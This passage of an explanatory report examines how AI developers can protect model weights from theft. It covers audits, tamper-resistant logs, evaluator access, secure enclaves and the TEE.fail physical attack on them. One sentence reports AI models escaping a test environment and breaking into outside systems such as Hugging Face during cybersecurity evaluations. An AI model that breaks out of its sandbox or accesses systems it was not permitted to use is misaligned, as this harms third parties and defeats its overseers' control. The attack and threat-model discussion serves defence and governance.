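Zwetsloot also cites an American advisory board's conclusion that the Defense Department was good at innovating but bad at adopting innovations. This is a fair reason not to worry too much about theft, because an army with a stolen model still has to connect it to its own equipment, train people to use it and trust it in a crisis. But a company or a hacking group can often use a stolen model with much less preparation.

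His readings on diffusion cover military technology, nuclear proliferation and cruise missiles, but none is about espionage or the theft of technology. The syllabus also has a section on cyber conflict, which includes a book with "hacking" in its title. The syllabus came from the same group, so it isn't independent evidence about the wider field. GovAI (2018), the annual report of Dafoe's centre, lists the syllabus among the centre's publications, along with the research agenda and the Malicious Use report. The centre had only five full-time researchers, and none of its summaries of that year's work mentions the security of AI laboratories.

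### Could closing research start a race?

Measures to keep a lead may provoke the kind of race in which a lead is valuable. If a laboratory stops publishing, or a government classifies its work, competitors may conclude that it has found something important. They may then keep their own research secret and spend more to catch up.

Dafoe told Wiblin and Harris that an arms race can begin just because one side believes that the other side thinks it is in one. His example was Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Putin was talking to students about their science projects, and he added that Russia would share its AI with others because a race would be dangerous. News organisations around the world reported the first part, and national security experts took it seriously. A government that closed its AI research would send a much stronger signal than an offhand remark.

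Countries that fall behind could also attack, as well as spend more. Zwetsloot notes that a state that expects a power shift may strike first to prevent it, even when it doesn't know whether or when its rival will get the new capability. Secrecy increases that uncertainty. In his slides on AI policy, Dafoe drew lessons from the attempts to put nuclear technology under international control, including that people reasoned terribly, especially under secrecy, and that cooperation depended on trust.

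But openness can start races too. The Soviet Union announced Sputnik, and within months the United States had reorganised its technology policy, even though the Eisenhower administration tried to play down the satellite's significance to the public. Dafoe thought the closest AI had come to such a moment was AlphaGo, which DeepMind publicly revealed in 2016, at least in countries where people esteem Go. A leader can alarm its competitors by displaying what it has as well as by hiding it, so the objection favours openness less clearly than it first seems to.

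The objection is also much weaker against protecting weights than against closing research. Companies routinely guard valuable files, so a laboratory that encrypts its models and limits who can copy them reveals little about how powerful they are. It can still publish its research and tell outsiders what its systems can do. State involvement, such as security clearances or classified data centres, would reveal more, and defending against foreign intelligence services may eventually require it. Most measures short of that would slow the spread of a finished model without giving competitors much new reason to race.

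## Security as a claim that outsiders can check

A laboratory that encrypts its weights and limits who can copy them still has to convince outsiders that it does. Customers, governments and competitors can't inspect its servers, and a developer with poor security would probably make the same assurances. In 2020 Brundage and colleagues asked what evidence would let outsiders check a developer's claims about security, as well as about safety, fairness and privacy.

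### From principles to evidence

By 2020, more than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles. The principles weren't binding, outsiders could rarely tell whether a company followed them, and critics had begun to talk of "ethics washing". Brundage and colleagues contrasted this with air travel, where passengers trust a manufacturer because of the technology, laws and institutions that make flying safe, not because of its advertising.

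Brundage and colleagues list "The cloud services on which our AI systems run are secure" as an example of a claim that AI developers make. Nobody could test this claim without knowing which threats the services are meant to withstand. A developer could make a narrower claim, for instance that nobody can open a model file without a second person's approval. But Brundage and colleagues conceded that narrow claims, though easier to verify, tend to matter less to the public than broad ones.

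To connect the two, they drew on a method that engineers use for aircraft and nuclear power stations. The engineers divide a broad claim, such as that a reactor is safe, into smaller ones. For each, they give evidence, such as test results or design documents, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. A claim without support counts as an assumption, so readers can see where the case is weak.

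Brundage and colleagues also hoped verification would reduce the pressure to race. A company that can't check whether its competitors are careful has a reason to assume they aren't, and to cut corners itself.

They recommended work on ten mechanisms but did not sort them by type of attack, so the last column below is an inference from their descriptions.

| Group | Mechanism | Recommendation | Bears on |
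|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions | Third-party auditing | A task force should study how to run and fund audits | Theft and manipulation, if auditors examine security |
| Institutions | Red teaming | Developers should run exercises and share methods | Either, depending on the target |
| Institutions | Bias and safety bounties | Developers should pilot them | Neither, unless developers extend them to security |
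| Institutions | Incident sharing | Developers should share more, including through joint channels | Manipulation |
| Software | Audit trails | Standards bodies should develop requirements for safety-critical uses | Either, depending on what the log records |
| Software | Interpretability (understanding how a model reaches its outputs) | Developers and funders should support research | Manipulation, indirectly |
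| Software | Privacy-preserving machine learning | Developers should build, share and use standard tools | Theft, through one of its techniques |
| Hardware | Secure hardware | Industry and academia should develop security features for AI chips | Theft and manipulation |
| Hardware | Precise measurement of computing power | At least one laboratory should account for a whole project | Neither |
| Hardware | Computing power for academics | Governments should pay for much more of it | Neither |

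In their last recommendation, Brundage and colleagues treated copying as useful. They wanted academics to be able to rebuild commercial models, because testers can find problems in a local copy that they would miss through remote access.

### Auditors and the records they need

Developers have good reasons to keep some things private, including trade secrets, personal data and systems that people could misuse. But they can also use these reasons as an excuse to avoid scrutiny. A third-party auditor can examine the private material in confidence and tell the public whether the developer's claims are true.

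The recommendation was modest because Brundage and colleagues knew of no established techniques for auditing AI, and because audits need funding. They left open whether the developer under audit, large companies jointly or taxpayers should pay. An auditor whose income depends on the developer has a reason to be lenient. In financial accounting, concern for reputation helps to prevent this, since companies prefer auditors whom others believe. Licensing might also help, but Brundage and colleagues doubted that one licence could cover such a varied field. Another idea was a "regulatory market", in which a government sets the safety level and private organisations compete to provide the detailed oversight.

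Auditors also need an audit trail, which is a log of the steps in a system's operation and sometimes in its design and testing. Flight recorders are one example. Industries such as nuclear power have standards that specify which records to keep, but AI had none, so Brundage and colleagues asked standards bodies to write them and publish them free of charge. They warned that choosing which records to keep means trading off completeness, efficiency and resistance to tampering.

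For theft, the most useful record would show who opened the weights, when, and from which machine. Brundage and colleagues give code changes, training runs and everything a model outputs as examples of AI records, but not access to weights. They also mention a proposed project to keep trustworthy logs of how people use data, and a developer could log access to model files in much the same way.

The log needs to resist tampering because an intruder with an administrator's password may delete the evidence. One protection is to give each entry a short code calculated from that entry and the previous code, so that changing an old entry changes every later code. If an auditor receives the newest code each day, nobody can rewrite the earlier entries without the auditor noticing. But the log still omits activity on anything that isn't monitored, such as a forgotten backup disk.

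A complete log of outputs also creates a new target, since a thief could use it to train an imitation of the model.

### Incidents that developers would rather not report

Companies usually publicise their successes and say little about their failures, which gives regulators and users a misleading picture of the risks. Brundage and colleagues wanted developers to publish cases in which an AI system did something harmful or potentially harmful, so that others could learn from them and ask better questions. A company that did this alone would take all the embarrassment for something that benefits everyone. They therefore proposed that a neutral organisation collect reports under a confidentiality agreement and remove the names. Private reports would go into an encrypted database, and researchers would look for patterns. Brundage and colleagues admitted that even regular sharing wouldn't show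 that a company had reported everything.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) defines an incident as undesired or unexpected behaviour by an AI system. A stolen model may behave exactly as its developer intended, so theft doesn't fit the definition, though the report mentions sharing "security-related AI incidents" in its discussion of red teaming. Anonymous reporting would also work badly for theft. If only five companies have a model worth stealing, an anonymous report of a theft narrows the possible victims to those five, and investors in all of them will want to know more.

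One company's disclosure can prompt another to look for the same problem. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its own test records, found three break-ins by Claude models, and reported them in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*.

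### Privacy tools and the theft of models

Privacy-preserving machine learning is a set of techniques for protecting the data and models used in AI. Brundage and colleagues distinguished between access to the raw data, inferences about the data from a trained model, and access to the model itself. They thought that too few developers had the skills to use the techniques and that no common standards existed for comparing them, so they recommended shared tools and measurements.

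Two of the best-known techniques, federated learning and differential privacy, protect only the data. In federated learning, many phones or organisations train a model together, each keeping its own data and sharing only its updates to the model. Differential privacy adds noise, which Brundage and colleagues illustrate with a survey. Each person secretly flips a coin and answers truthfully on heads. On tails, they flip again and let the second coin choose the answer. Suppose 300 of 1,000 people would truthfully say yes. About 500 people answer truthfully, giving about 150 yeses, and the other 500 give about 250 by chance. The researcher can subtract 250 from the total of about 400 and divide by 500 to estimate the true share, 30 per cent, but cannot tell whether any one person's yes was truthful.

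Brundage and colleagues say that these two techniques do not protect a model from theft. Federated learning may even increase the risk, because each participant normally receives a working copy of the model to train.

Encrypted computation addresses theft by letting people use a model without seeing its weights. One version splits each weight between two servers. Suppose a model multiplies its input by a single weight, 7. The owner picks a random number, 61, for the first server and gives the second server 46, so that the two numbers add up to 107. Both servers keep only the last two digits of every result, so 107 counts as 7. Because the first number is random, neither server can work out the weight from its own number. An auditor sends the input 5 to both. The first server calculates 305 and returns 05, the second calculates 230 and returns 30, and the auditor adds these to get 35, the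 correct answer.

The weight stays secret from the servers as long as they don't pool their numbers. Real networks include steps that the servers can't do separately, so they have to exchange messages, which slows the work down. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge the extra computation and communication. Encrypted computation also leaves extraction possible. In this tiny example, the auditor can divide 35 by 5 to learn the weight.

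### Testing the claim that nobody can copy a model

A developer could defend the claim that, over the past year, a criminal group with a million dollars could not have obtained its model's weights or a close imitation. In the engineers' method, the developer would then divide this claim into smaller ones. No evidence could establish the broader claim that no outsider can copy the model, because it covers every possible thief at any time in the future.

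| Smaller claim | Evidence | Who could inspect it | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer knows where every copy of the weights is | An inventory of servers and backups, with the results of a search for stray copies | An auditor, including at the company that hosts the servers | Third-party auditing |
| Only 40 named people can open the files, and the system records each time they do | The list of permissions and a log that resists tampering | An auditor | Audit trails |
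| Nobody can move the files out unnoticed | Network settings and the report of a team that tried | An auditor or a government security agency | Red teaming |
| Customers can't rebuild the model from its answers | Results of extraction attempts with a stated budget | Anyone with an account and enough computing power | Bounties that cover security, and computing power for academics |

Secure hardware could support the second and third claims by making the files useless away from particular chips.

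An auditor can check some of this evidence quickly, such as a limit on how much data the servers can send out per second, without seeing the weights. If the weights take up a terabyte and the limit is one megabyte per second in total, copying them over the network takes more than 11 days. If staff investigate unusual traffic within a day, a thief gets less than 9 per cent of the file. The limit doesn't stop an employee from carrying out a disk, so the second claim has to cover that route.

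The red team's report is harder to interpret. If a team makes ten independent attempts and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, because at that rate all ten attempts would fail about one time in 20 (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). That limit applies only to attackers like those in the test, and a foreign intelligence service may be much better. All four claims also have to be true. An auditor who is 95 per cent sure of each, and treats them as independent, should be only about 81 per cent sure of all four.

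Even strong evidence of security doesn't prove that nobody has a copy of the model. In an appendix on arms control, Brundage and colleagues note that inspectors can count and track chips, whereas people can reproduce and distribute models at almost no cost. An auditor can only judge whether a theft was likely to succeed and to leave traces.

### Access as a route for theft

An auditor with access to a developer's systems could copy something valuable, take what they learn to a competitor, or have a password stolen by an intruder, and a more thorough audit increases the potential loss.

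Brundage and colleagues discuss part of this problem. They write that auditors need "privileged and secured access", that the proposed task force should find ways to handle sensitive intellectual property, and that the treatment of proprietary data will be difficult whoever does the oversight. They also suggest that encrypted computation could let a developer share a sensitive model with auditors more securely. That suggestion makes sense only if a shared model might leak, but they do not describe auditors as a possible route for theft. They also don't mention that an auditor can query an encrypted model but can't examine its internal workings, even though their recommendation on interpretability was supposed to make such examination possible.

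The conflict is milder for an audit of security than for an audit of the model's behaviour. To check who can open the weights, an auditor needs to see access permissions, logs and test reports, but rarely the weights themselves. These documents show where the defences are weak, so the auditor's notes need protection too.

An audit may also reduce the overall risk of theft. Suppose 50 employees can reach the weights, and each has a 0.2 per cent chance per year of causing a leak. The yearly risk of a leak is about 9.5 per cent. Giving six auditors the same access raises it to about 10.6 per cent. If the auditors' advice then halves the risk from each person, the total falls to about 5.4 per cent. But if they find nothing to fix, the developer has taken the extra risk only to gain public trust.

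### Compulsory audits in Illinois

In 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of large AI developers. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and adds duties for the largest developers, including an annual audit. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the start date for audits as 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor examines whether the developer complies with the Act and assesses its internal controls for doing so.

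The Act addresses the conflict over access. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the developer must provide everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it published in redacted form. In return, the developer may impose security and confidentiality rules, which the auditor must follow, according to DLA Piper (2026). The public gets a summary and a redacted report. This is close to what Brundage and colleagues had in mind, though a developer could use strict security rules to slow an unwelcome auditor.

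The Act at least partly covers the security of model weights. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*, written before the governor signed the bill, lists unauthorised access to weights among the incidents that developers must report within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to life or safety. An auditor could therefore check whether a developer reported such access on time.

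How much further the Act goes depends on its details. Skadden describes the Act and California's SB 53 as broadly similar, so those details may follow California's. California requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights. If Illinois does too, auditors will have to check whether developers follow those plans. But California requires developers to report unauthorised access to weights only when it results in death or injury. The same condition in Illinois would let a developer leave most thefts unreported.

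Employees may notice weak security before an auditor does. Brundage and colleagues called safe channels for employees to raise concerns a foundation for verifying claims, and Illinois now requires large developers to have an anonymous channel. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), employees who report a concern must also receive monthly updates.

Other governments are also considering outside checks. DLA Piper describes a draft federal bill that would have the government license private organisations to audit large developers, and a Virginia law that requires a study of a similar scheme. The federal draft combines the licensing and private oversight that the 2020 report suggested.

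### Voluntary audits and embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, an independent auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a board committee. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary, and according to Business Standard's *US AI accord* it specifies no common auditor or testing method.

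None of the accord's four promises mentions model weights. The text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) commits the companies to monitoring their models' cybersecurity capabilities and ensuring that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". These commitments protect other people's computers from the models but don't address theft of the models themselves. A company could ask its auditor to examine the security of its weights, but the accord doesn't require it.

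Earlier that month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his argument that they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company trains, deploys and safeguards its models as it says it does. His proposal shares the central idea of the 2020 report, but with permanent evaluators instead of occasional auditors. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give evaluators the same access.

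Anthropic began in October with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto the findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what was redacted. Evaluators on the lowest tier of access see less and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

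During the negotiations, AI companies feared that embedded evaluators would take secrets to competitors, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The remedies under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Watching the evaluators might deter theft, but it could also make employees less willing to speak frankly to them. A person with knowledge of past dealings said that information the companies consider secret can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risks, so the two sides argue over redactions.

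In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomed the agreements but judged that they fell short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. Weeks earlier, OpenAI had dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC reporting relayed in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). The same article quotes Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asking who will pay for evaluators' work. The 2020 report had left that question to its task force.

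The published descriptions of these arrangements do not list weight security among the evaluators' tasks. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the purpose as sharing evidence and conclusions about the risks of building Anthropic's models. Those risks could include theft, and Amodei has separately called for stronger protection against it. An evaluator with employee-like access could examine permissions, access logs and red team reports without being able to copy a model.

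## Secure hardware against copying

An intruder who takes over a server's operating system can often change or bypass access permissions and logs, because these are usually software. Secure hardware moves part of the protection into the processor, where that intruder can't reach it. Of the measures in the 2018 and 2020 reports by Brundage and colleagues, it comes closest to a remedy for model theft.

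### A model that can move but not multiply

By 2018, developers increasingly trained and ran AI on specialised chips. These included graphics processors (GPUs), which are good at doing many simple calculations at once, and chips built only for machine learning, such as Google's TPUs. Brundage and colleagues thought this specialisation could make secure hardware much more feasible for AI than for computers in general.

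At the Oxford workshop, participants discussed a chip that would stop anyone from copying a trained model off it "without the original copy first being deleted". The owner could still move the model to another machine, but the number of copies would stay the same. The participants wanted to prevent theft and also to limit how many AI systems of a certain type or capability existed, in case the capability was dangerous in the wrong hands or its rapid spread would do economic, social or political harm.

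The copy-and-delete rule would also make theft easier to notice, because the original would be gone, as with stolen uranium. The owner would lose the model altogether, since a backup is a second copy and the rule would not allow one.

Brundage and colleagues also suggested tamper-proof chips, which already existed for cryptography. Some show visible signs if anyone has interfered with them, and some have a layout so obscure that examining it costs too much. They saw three uses for such chips in AI:

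- Outsiders could not work out how a system operates from the signals its hardware gives off.
- A thief who stole the hardware could not use it to duplicate the AI.
- An organisation could make a believable promise to run a system safely, by building certain rules into a chip that would break down if anyone altered it.

They added access restrictions and audits at the level of the hardware, and proposed a reference design that chip makers could adopt.

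They had doubts about all of this. Secure processors cost significantly more than ordinary ones, and as far as they knew, nobody had developed any for AI. They asked whether governments could create incentives to use secure processors despite the price. A manufacturer or somebody else in the supply chain could also weaken the chips to spy on the buyer or sabotage the equipment, and it was unclear who could make sellers in many countries follow a common security standard. These were research questions, and a company that wanted to protect a model in 2018 could not have bought the hardware they described.

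### The 2020 recommendation

Two years later Brundage and colleagues named theft in the first line of their problem statement. They wrote that hardware security can provide "strong assurances against theft of data and models". One form of it is the secure enclave, a protected area in which a processor keeps code and data away from the rest of the machine. An iPhone, for example, keeps the data for face recognition in one. But enclaves were available only on general-purpose hardware, and developers were moving their largest models to specialised accelerators.

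Adding enclaves to accelerators would be expensive. Each new chip design would need its own security work, and a small company that sells few chips of each design would have few sales to spread the cost over. Brundage and colleagues also suspected that some accelerators would need a different kind of protection.

Early results on ordinary processors were encouraging. In one cited experiment, researchers trained a small image recognition model inside an enclave. Each pass through the training data took 12.9 minutes instead of 12.3, about 5 per cent longer, and the finished model was slightly less accurate (90.8 per cent against 92.4).

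"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" (2020) recommended that industry and academia work together on security features for AI accelerators, or otherwise agree on best practices for using secure hardware in machine learning. It described a guarantee that "a model will never leave a particular chip" as the most promising feature. This is stricter than the 2018 rule, which allowed the model to move.

Here the 2020 report treats stolen models as a problem in their own right, but its recommendation doesn't mention theft. Brundage and colleagues' example of a concern that might matter especially on AI chips was unauthorised access to users' data. A chip maker could have followed their advice by protecting users' questions to a model while leaving its weights exposed.

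### How the weights reach the chip

Encryption protects model weights on a disk or crossing a network, but a processor ordinarily has to decrypt them to calculate with them. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, explain that the weights therefore sit in readable form in a server's memory while the model runs. The operating system can read them there, and so can the hypervisor, the program that divides one physical machine among several customers. Confidential computing, or computing inside enclaves, is meant to prevent this.

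A secure enclave relies on two kinds of key that software outside it can't read. The processor uses the first to encrypt everything the enclave writes to memory and decrypt it when the enclave reads it back, so an administrator who copies the memory gets only scrambled data. The second is a signing key that identifies the hardware as genuine. Only the hardware should be able to produce a signature with this key, and anyone can check that signature using public information from the manufacturer.

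The signing key allows remote attestation, in which the hardware provides evidence of what code it is running. As the machine starts up, the hardware calculates a short fingerprint of each program it loads. Changing a single character of a program completely changes its fingerprint.

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, describes how a developer could use these parts to run a model on somebody else's computers.

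1. The developer encrypts the weights and puts them in ordinary cloud storage. The key that decrypts them goes to a key server, along with a rule about which programs may have it.
2. The cloud company's machine starts the enclave, and the hardware takes the fingerprint of the program inside.
3. That program creates a temporary pair of keys, a public one for locking messages and a private one for unlocking them. The hardware signs a statement that contains the fingerprint and the public key.
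4. The key server checks the signature and the fingerprint. If both are right, it locks the key to the weights with the temporary public key and sends it.
5. The program unlocks the key, decrypts the weights inside the enclave and begins to answer questions. The answers leave the enclave and the weights stay.

If an intruder adds one line to the program so that it saves the decrypted weights to a disk, the program's fingerprint changes and the key server does not send the key. An intruder who records the exchange with an unmodified enclave gets nothing useful, because the private key never leaves that enclave.

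### Who is stopped

An enclave protects the weights well against people who control the surrounding machine, but poorly against those who control the rules or the approved program.

| Attacker | Stopped? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A thief who steals disks or copies the stored files | Yes, for now | The files are useless without the key |
| A cloud administrator who controls the server's software | Yes, if the cloud company doesn't also control the key server | The administrator can't read the enclave's memory |
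| An intruder who replaces the program in the enclave | Yes | The fingerprint no longer matches |
| An employee who is allowed to edit the key server's rules | No | They can approve a program that leaks the weights |
| An intruder who controls the approved program | No | The program has to decrypt the weights to do its job |
| A customer who extracts an imitation through queries | No | The customer needs only the answers |

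Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that someone who steals encrypted files, as in the first row, can store them for years and wait for the key to leak or the encryption to fail. This is less serious for a model that will soon be out of date than for one that would still be dangerous in ten years.

How well secure hardware protects model weights from a cloud administrator depends a lot on where the key server is. The most convenient place is the cloud company that also runs the model, but then the company could technically use the key itself. An intruder who took over the developer's administrator account there could also find the encrypted weights and change the rule that protects them. The developer can instead run its own key server, which is harder to build well, or put the key server inside the enclave.

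Attestation shows that the expected program is running, but not that the program is safe. An approved program may have a bug that lets an attacker take control of it, or an intruder may have inserted malicious code before anyone took its fingerprint. An old version with a known flaw remains dangerous until somebody removes it from the key server's list.

Insiders remain a risk, but there may be far fewer of them. Suppose 200 administrators can read the memory of the servers that run a model, and each has a 0.2 per cent chance per year of causing a leak. The yearly risk is about 33 per cent. If the developer moves the model into enclaves and only five people, each with the same chance of causing a leak, can change the rules or approve new code, the risk falls to about 1 per cent. The developer can reduce it further by requiring two of the five to agree to every change.

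### What companies have built

Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) calls NVIDIA's H100 the first GPU to support confidential computing. The H100's enclave covers the entire chip. The CPU that sends it work also handles the weights, so the CPU needs an enclave too. The later B200, which Asad and Grunseid tested, encrypts the connections between the CPU and the GPU and among GPUs that share a model. This is close to what Brundage and colleagues recommended in 2020, though NVIDIA's customers had their own reasons to want it, such as keeping patient records or business secrets from a cloud company.

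Enclaves have also become easier to use. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says that early versions had little memory and needed specially written software. (TEE stands for trusted execution environment, another name for an enclave.) Google, Microsoft and Tencent now rent out confidential virtual machines, in which the enclave holds a whole operating system and runs ordinary programs.

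OpenAI publicly asked for this protection on 3 May 2024, in *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI*, OpenAI's first proposal was trusted computing for AI accelerators, so that developers could verify each GPU cryptographically and keep the weights encrypted until they load them. OpenAI argued that the weight files embody the power of the algorithms, data and computing resources behind them. This is a much more direct case for protecting weights than either earlier report made. A job advertisement, *Hardware Platform Security Architect*, shows OpenAI recruiting someone to align new hardware with its "trusted computing and cryptographic requirements", but not how much of the system exists.

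In *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025), Anthropic described a project to protect model weights and users' privacy. Because some accelerators lacked full support for confidential computing, Anthropic was building a small trusted program, the loader, to stand between them and the rest of the system. Only the loader can decrypt the weights, and it accepts only code that an automated system has signed after several engineers have reviewed it. As long as the loader works, engineers can change everything outside it as often as they like without putting the weights at risk.

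The design still had a large gap in June 2025 because there was no well-established way to share encrypted memory with an accelerator. Anthropic therefore relied on its cloud companies to guard the buildings and the hypervisor. It described the work as being at an early stage and asked chip designers to add the missing features.

Other companies already sell or run services of this kind, mostly to protect their customers' data. Cohere, which develops language models for businesses, offers Model Vault Encrypted, which runs models in confidential virtual machines and uses an Intel service for attestation, as Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains. The goal, according to Cohere's *Security Model*, is to keep a customer's questions and answers hidden from everyone else, including Cohere and the model's supplier. A 2026 forum post, *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, reports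 that Apple, Google and Meta run private AI clouds on similar principles. It points out that the same arrangement can protect weights, because a thief would have to break the defences that guard users' questions.

That benefit isn't automatic. A service can encrypt every question and still keep an unencrypted copy of its model on a server elsewhere.

### What it costs

The 2018 worry about slower performance has proved partly justified. An early test, *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* by Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), found that the H100's confidential mode slowed most typical queries to a language model by less than 7 per cent. *Confidential LLM Inference* by Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025) reported a 4 to 8 per cent loss of throughput, the amount of work the chip completes in a given time. The loss shrank as the chip handled more text at once.

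Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found a considerably larger slowdown. With requests arriving at a fixed rate, the throughput gap was 17.7 per cent for a smaller model and 21.1 per cent for a larger one. These percentages are relative to the slower speed, so they represent the extra capacity an operator would need. Relative to normal speed, the losses are about 15 and 17.5 per cent. The larger model also reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests. They advise reserving 15 to 25 per cent more capacity as a starting point.

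Asad and Grunseid, whose company Confidential.ai has a commercial interest in the technology, report the lowest losses and offer an explanation for the high ones. On the newer B200, a well-configured system lost only about 1 to 3 per cent of its throughput, while standard software lost 30 to 40 per cent. The calculations ran at nearly full speed. The delay came from communication, because every command from the processor to the GPU has to pass through an encrypted channel, which adds at least 12 millionths of a second.

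Their test program sent about 181 such commands for each step in generating text. Sending them one at a time made each step take 2.41 times as long as it would without encryption. When the researchers recorded all the commands in advance and sent them as a single bundle, each step took only 4 per cent longer.

A company that needs 1,000 GPUs in normal mode would need about 30 more at a 3 per cent loss of speed, and about 210 more at a 17.5 per cent loss. Thirty extra GPUs seems a small expense for protecting an expensive model, but 210 may be enough to make a company put off the decision. These studies measured speed rather than the price of the chips, and Asad and Grunseid did not test whether the protection works.

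The performance loss is larger for training. Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 10 to 13 per cent on eight GPUs in one server, all of it from encrypted communication among the GPUs. They expect training across several servers to be harder under encryption but did not measure it, and the largest models need many servers. This leaves a weak point in the scheme, because a developer that trains a model outside an enclave has readable weights on its servers before it encrypts them.

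### Attackers who can touch the machine

In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology published TEE.fail, an attack that defeats the enclaves on recent Intel and AMD server processors. SecurityWeek reports that the attack requires physical access to the machine. The attacker places a device between the processor and its memory and studies the encrypted traffic that passes through. The researchers recovered secret keys this way, including those that sign attestations.

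Stealing a signing key does more damage than reading one server's memory. The key server can't inspect a machine directly, so it relies on the signature. Someone who can forge the signature can make an unprotected machine pass for a genuine enclave, and the key server may then send it the key that decrypts the weights. According to SecurityWeek, the attack also undermines confidential computing on NVIDIA's GPUs, because an attacker can run AI workloads without the protection the attestation is supposed to confirm.

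Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) notes that two earlier attacks of this type, published by separate groups, worked only on an older generation of processors and memory. Intel considers such physical attacks out of scope, meaning it never promised to prevent them. AMD takes the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and plans no fix.

This limit is reasonable for many customers. Someone who breaks into a company's network from another country can't attach a device to a circuit board, and Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* describes enclaves as promising protection from attackers who fully control a system's software. But a cloud company's staff can touch the machines, and so can a government that controls the territory where a data centre stands. For the most dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a standard from the research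 organisation RAND, which calls for enclaves that also withstand physical attacks. Intel's and AMD's processors don't meet that standard by themselves, so developers still need guards, cameras and trustworthy technicians.

The research also supports what Brundage and colleagues wrote in 2020. They acknowledged that researchers had sometimes defeated enclaves, but argued that an enclave still forces an attacker to take relatively extreme measures. Opening a server inside a guarded building is relatively extreme, though perhaps not for an intelligence service.

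### How much of the 2018 idea exists

| Idea from 2018 | State in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chips that let a model move but not multiply | Absent from the published designs of Pattern Labs and Anthropic |
| Stolen hardware that can't be used to duplicate an AI | Partly available, with weak protection against physical attacks |
| Access restrictions and audits | Available, mostly through key servers and their logs |
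| Promises built into a chip | Proposed |
| Affordable secure processors for AI | Available on some GPUs, at a cost in speed that varies widely |

Some of the missing features still have advocates. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* proposes adding mechanisms to AI chips that would let countries verify compliance with an agreement on advanced AI and enforce some of its terms automatically. The mechanisms would have to resist tampering even by governments. The proposal develops the 2018 idea of a promise built into hardware, but the TEE.fail attack shows that current chips are far from that level of resistance. OpenAI's head of hardware has asked for related features, including kill switches in AI clusters and monitoring for abnormal behaviour, according to TechRadar's *The models are really devious*.

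The copy-and-delete rule has made the least progress. Confidential computing controls where a model can run but doesn't limit how many copies of it exist. Anyone with access to the storage can duplicate the encrypted file, and the chips will neither prevent this nor record it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise destroying the readable weights once a developer has encrypted them, which is the closest their design comes to deletion. Staff have to do this themselves, and no hardware checks that they did.

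The 2020 version of the guarantee has held up better. If the system works as intended, unencrypted weights never leave the enclave, although the enclave may span several chips and encrypted weights can go anywhere.

Nobody seems to have built the stricter rule, for good practical reasons. A company that serves millions of customers needs to run many copies of its model at once and keep backups. If the only copy of a model is spread over eight chips, each with a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year, the owner has a nearly 8 per cent chance of losing it every year. For a model that cost $100 million to train, that is an expected loss of almost $8 million a year, more than many owners would pay to prevent copying.

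A key server could deliver part of what the workshop participants wanted. It could release the key to no more than, say, 500 enclaves at a time, and require proof that one has shut down before approving another. The developer would then know how many copies were running, and a stolen file would be useless outside those enclaves. But whoever controls the server could raise the limit, whereas the chip imagined in 2018 would have held its owner to the limit as well.

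## Why theft of trained models got so little attention

At the Oxford workshop, participants imagined a chip that would delete a model rather than let anyone copy it. The report that followed doesn't suggest the much simpler measure of letting only a few people open the model's files. So Brundage and colleagues knew that someone might steal a model and thought it could matter, but they did not pursue the subject. Dafoe did not pursue it either, though his argument about races came very close to it.

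### The gap by a later standard

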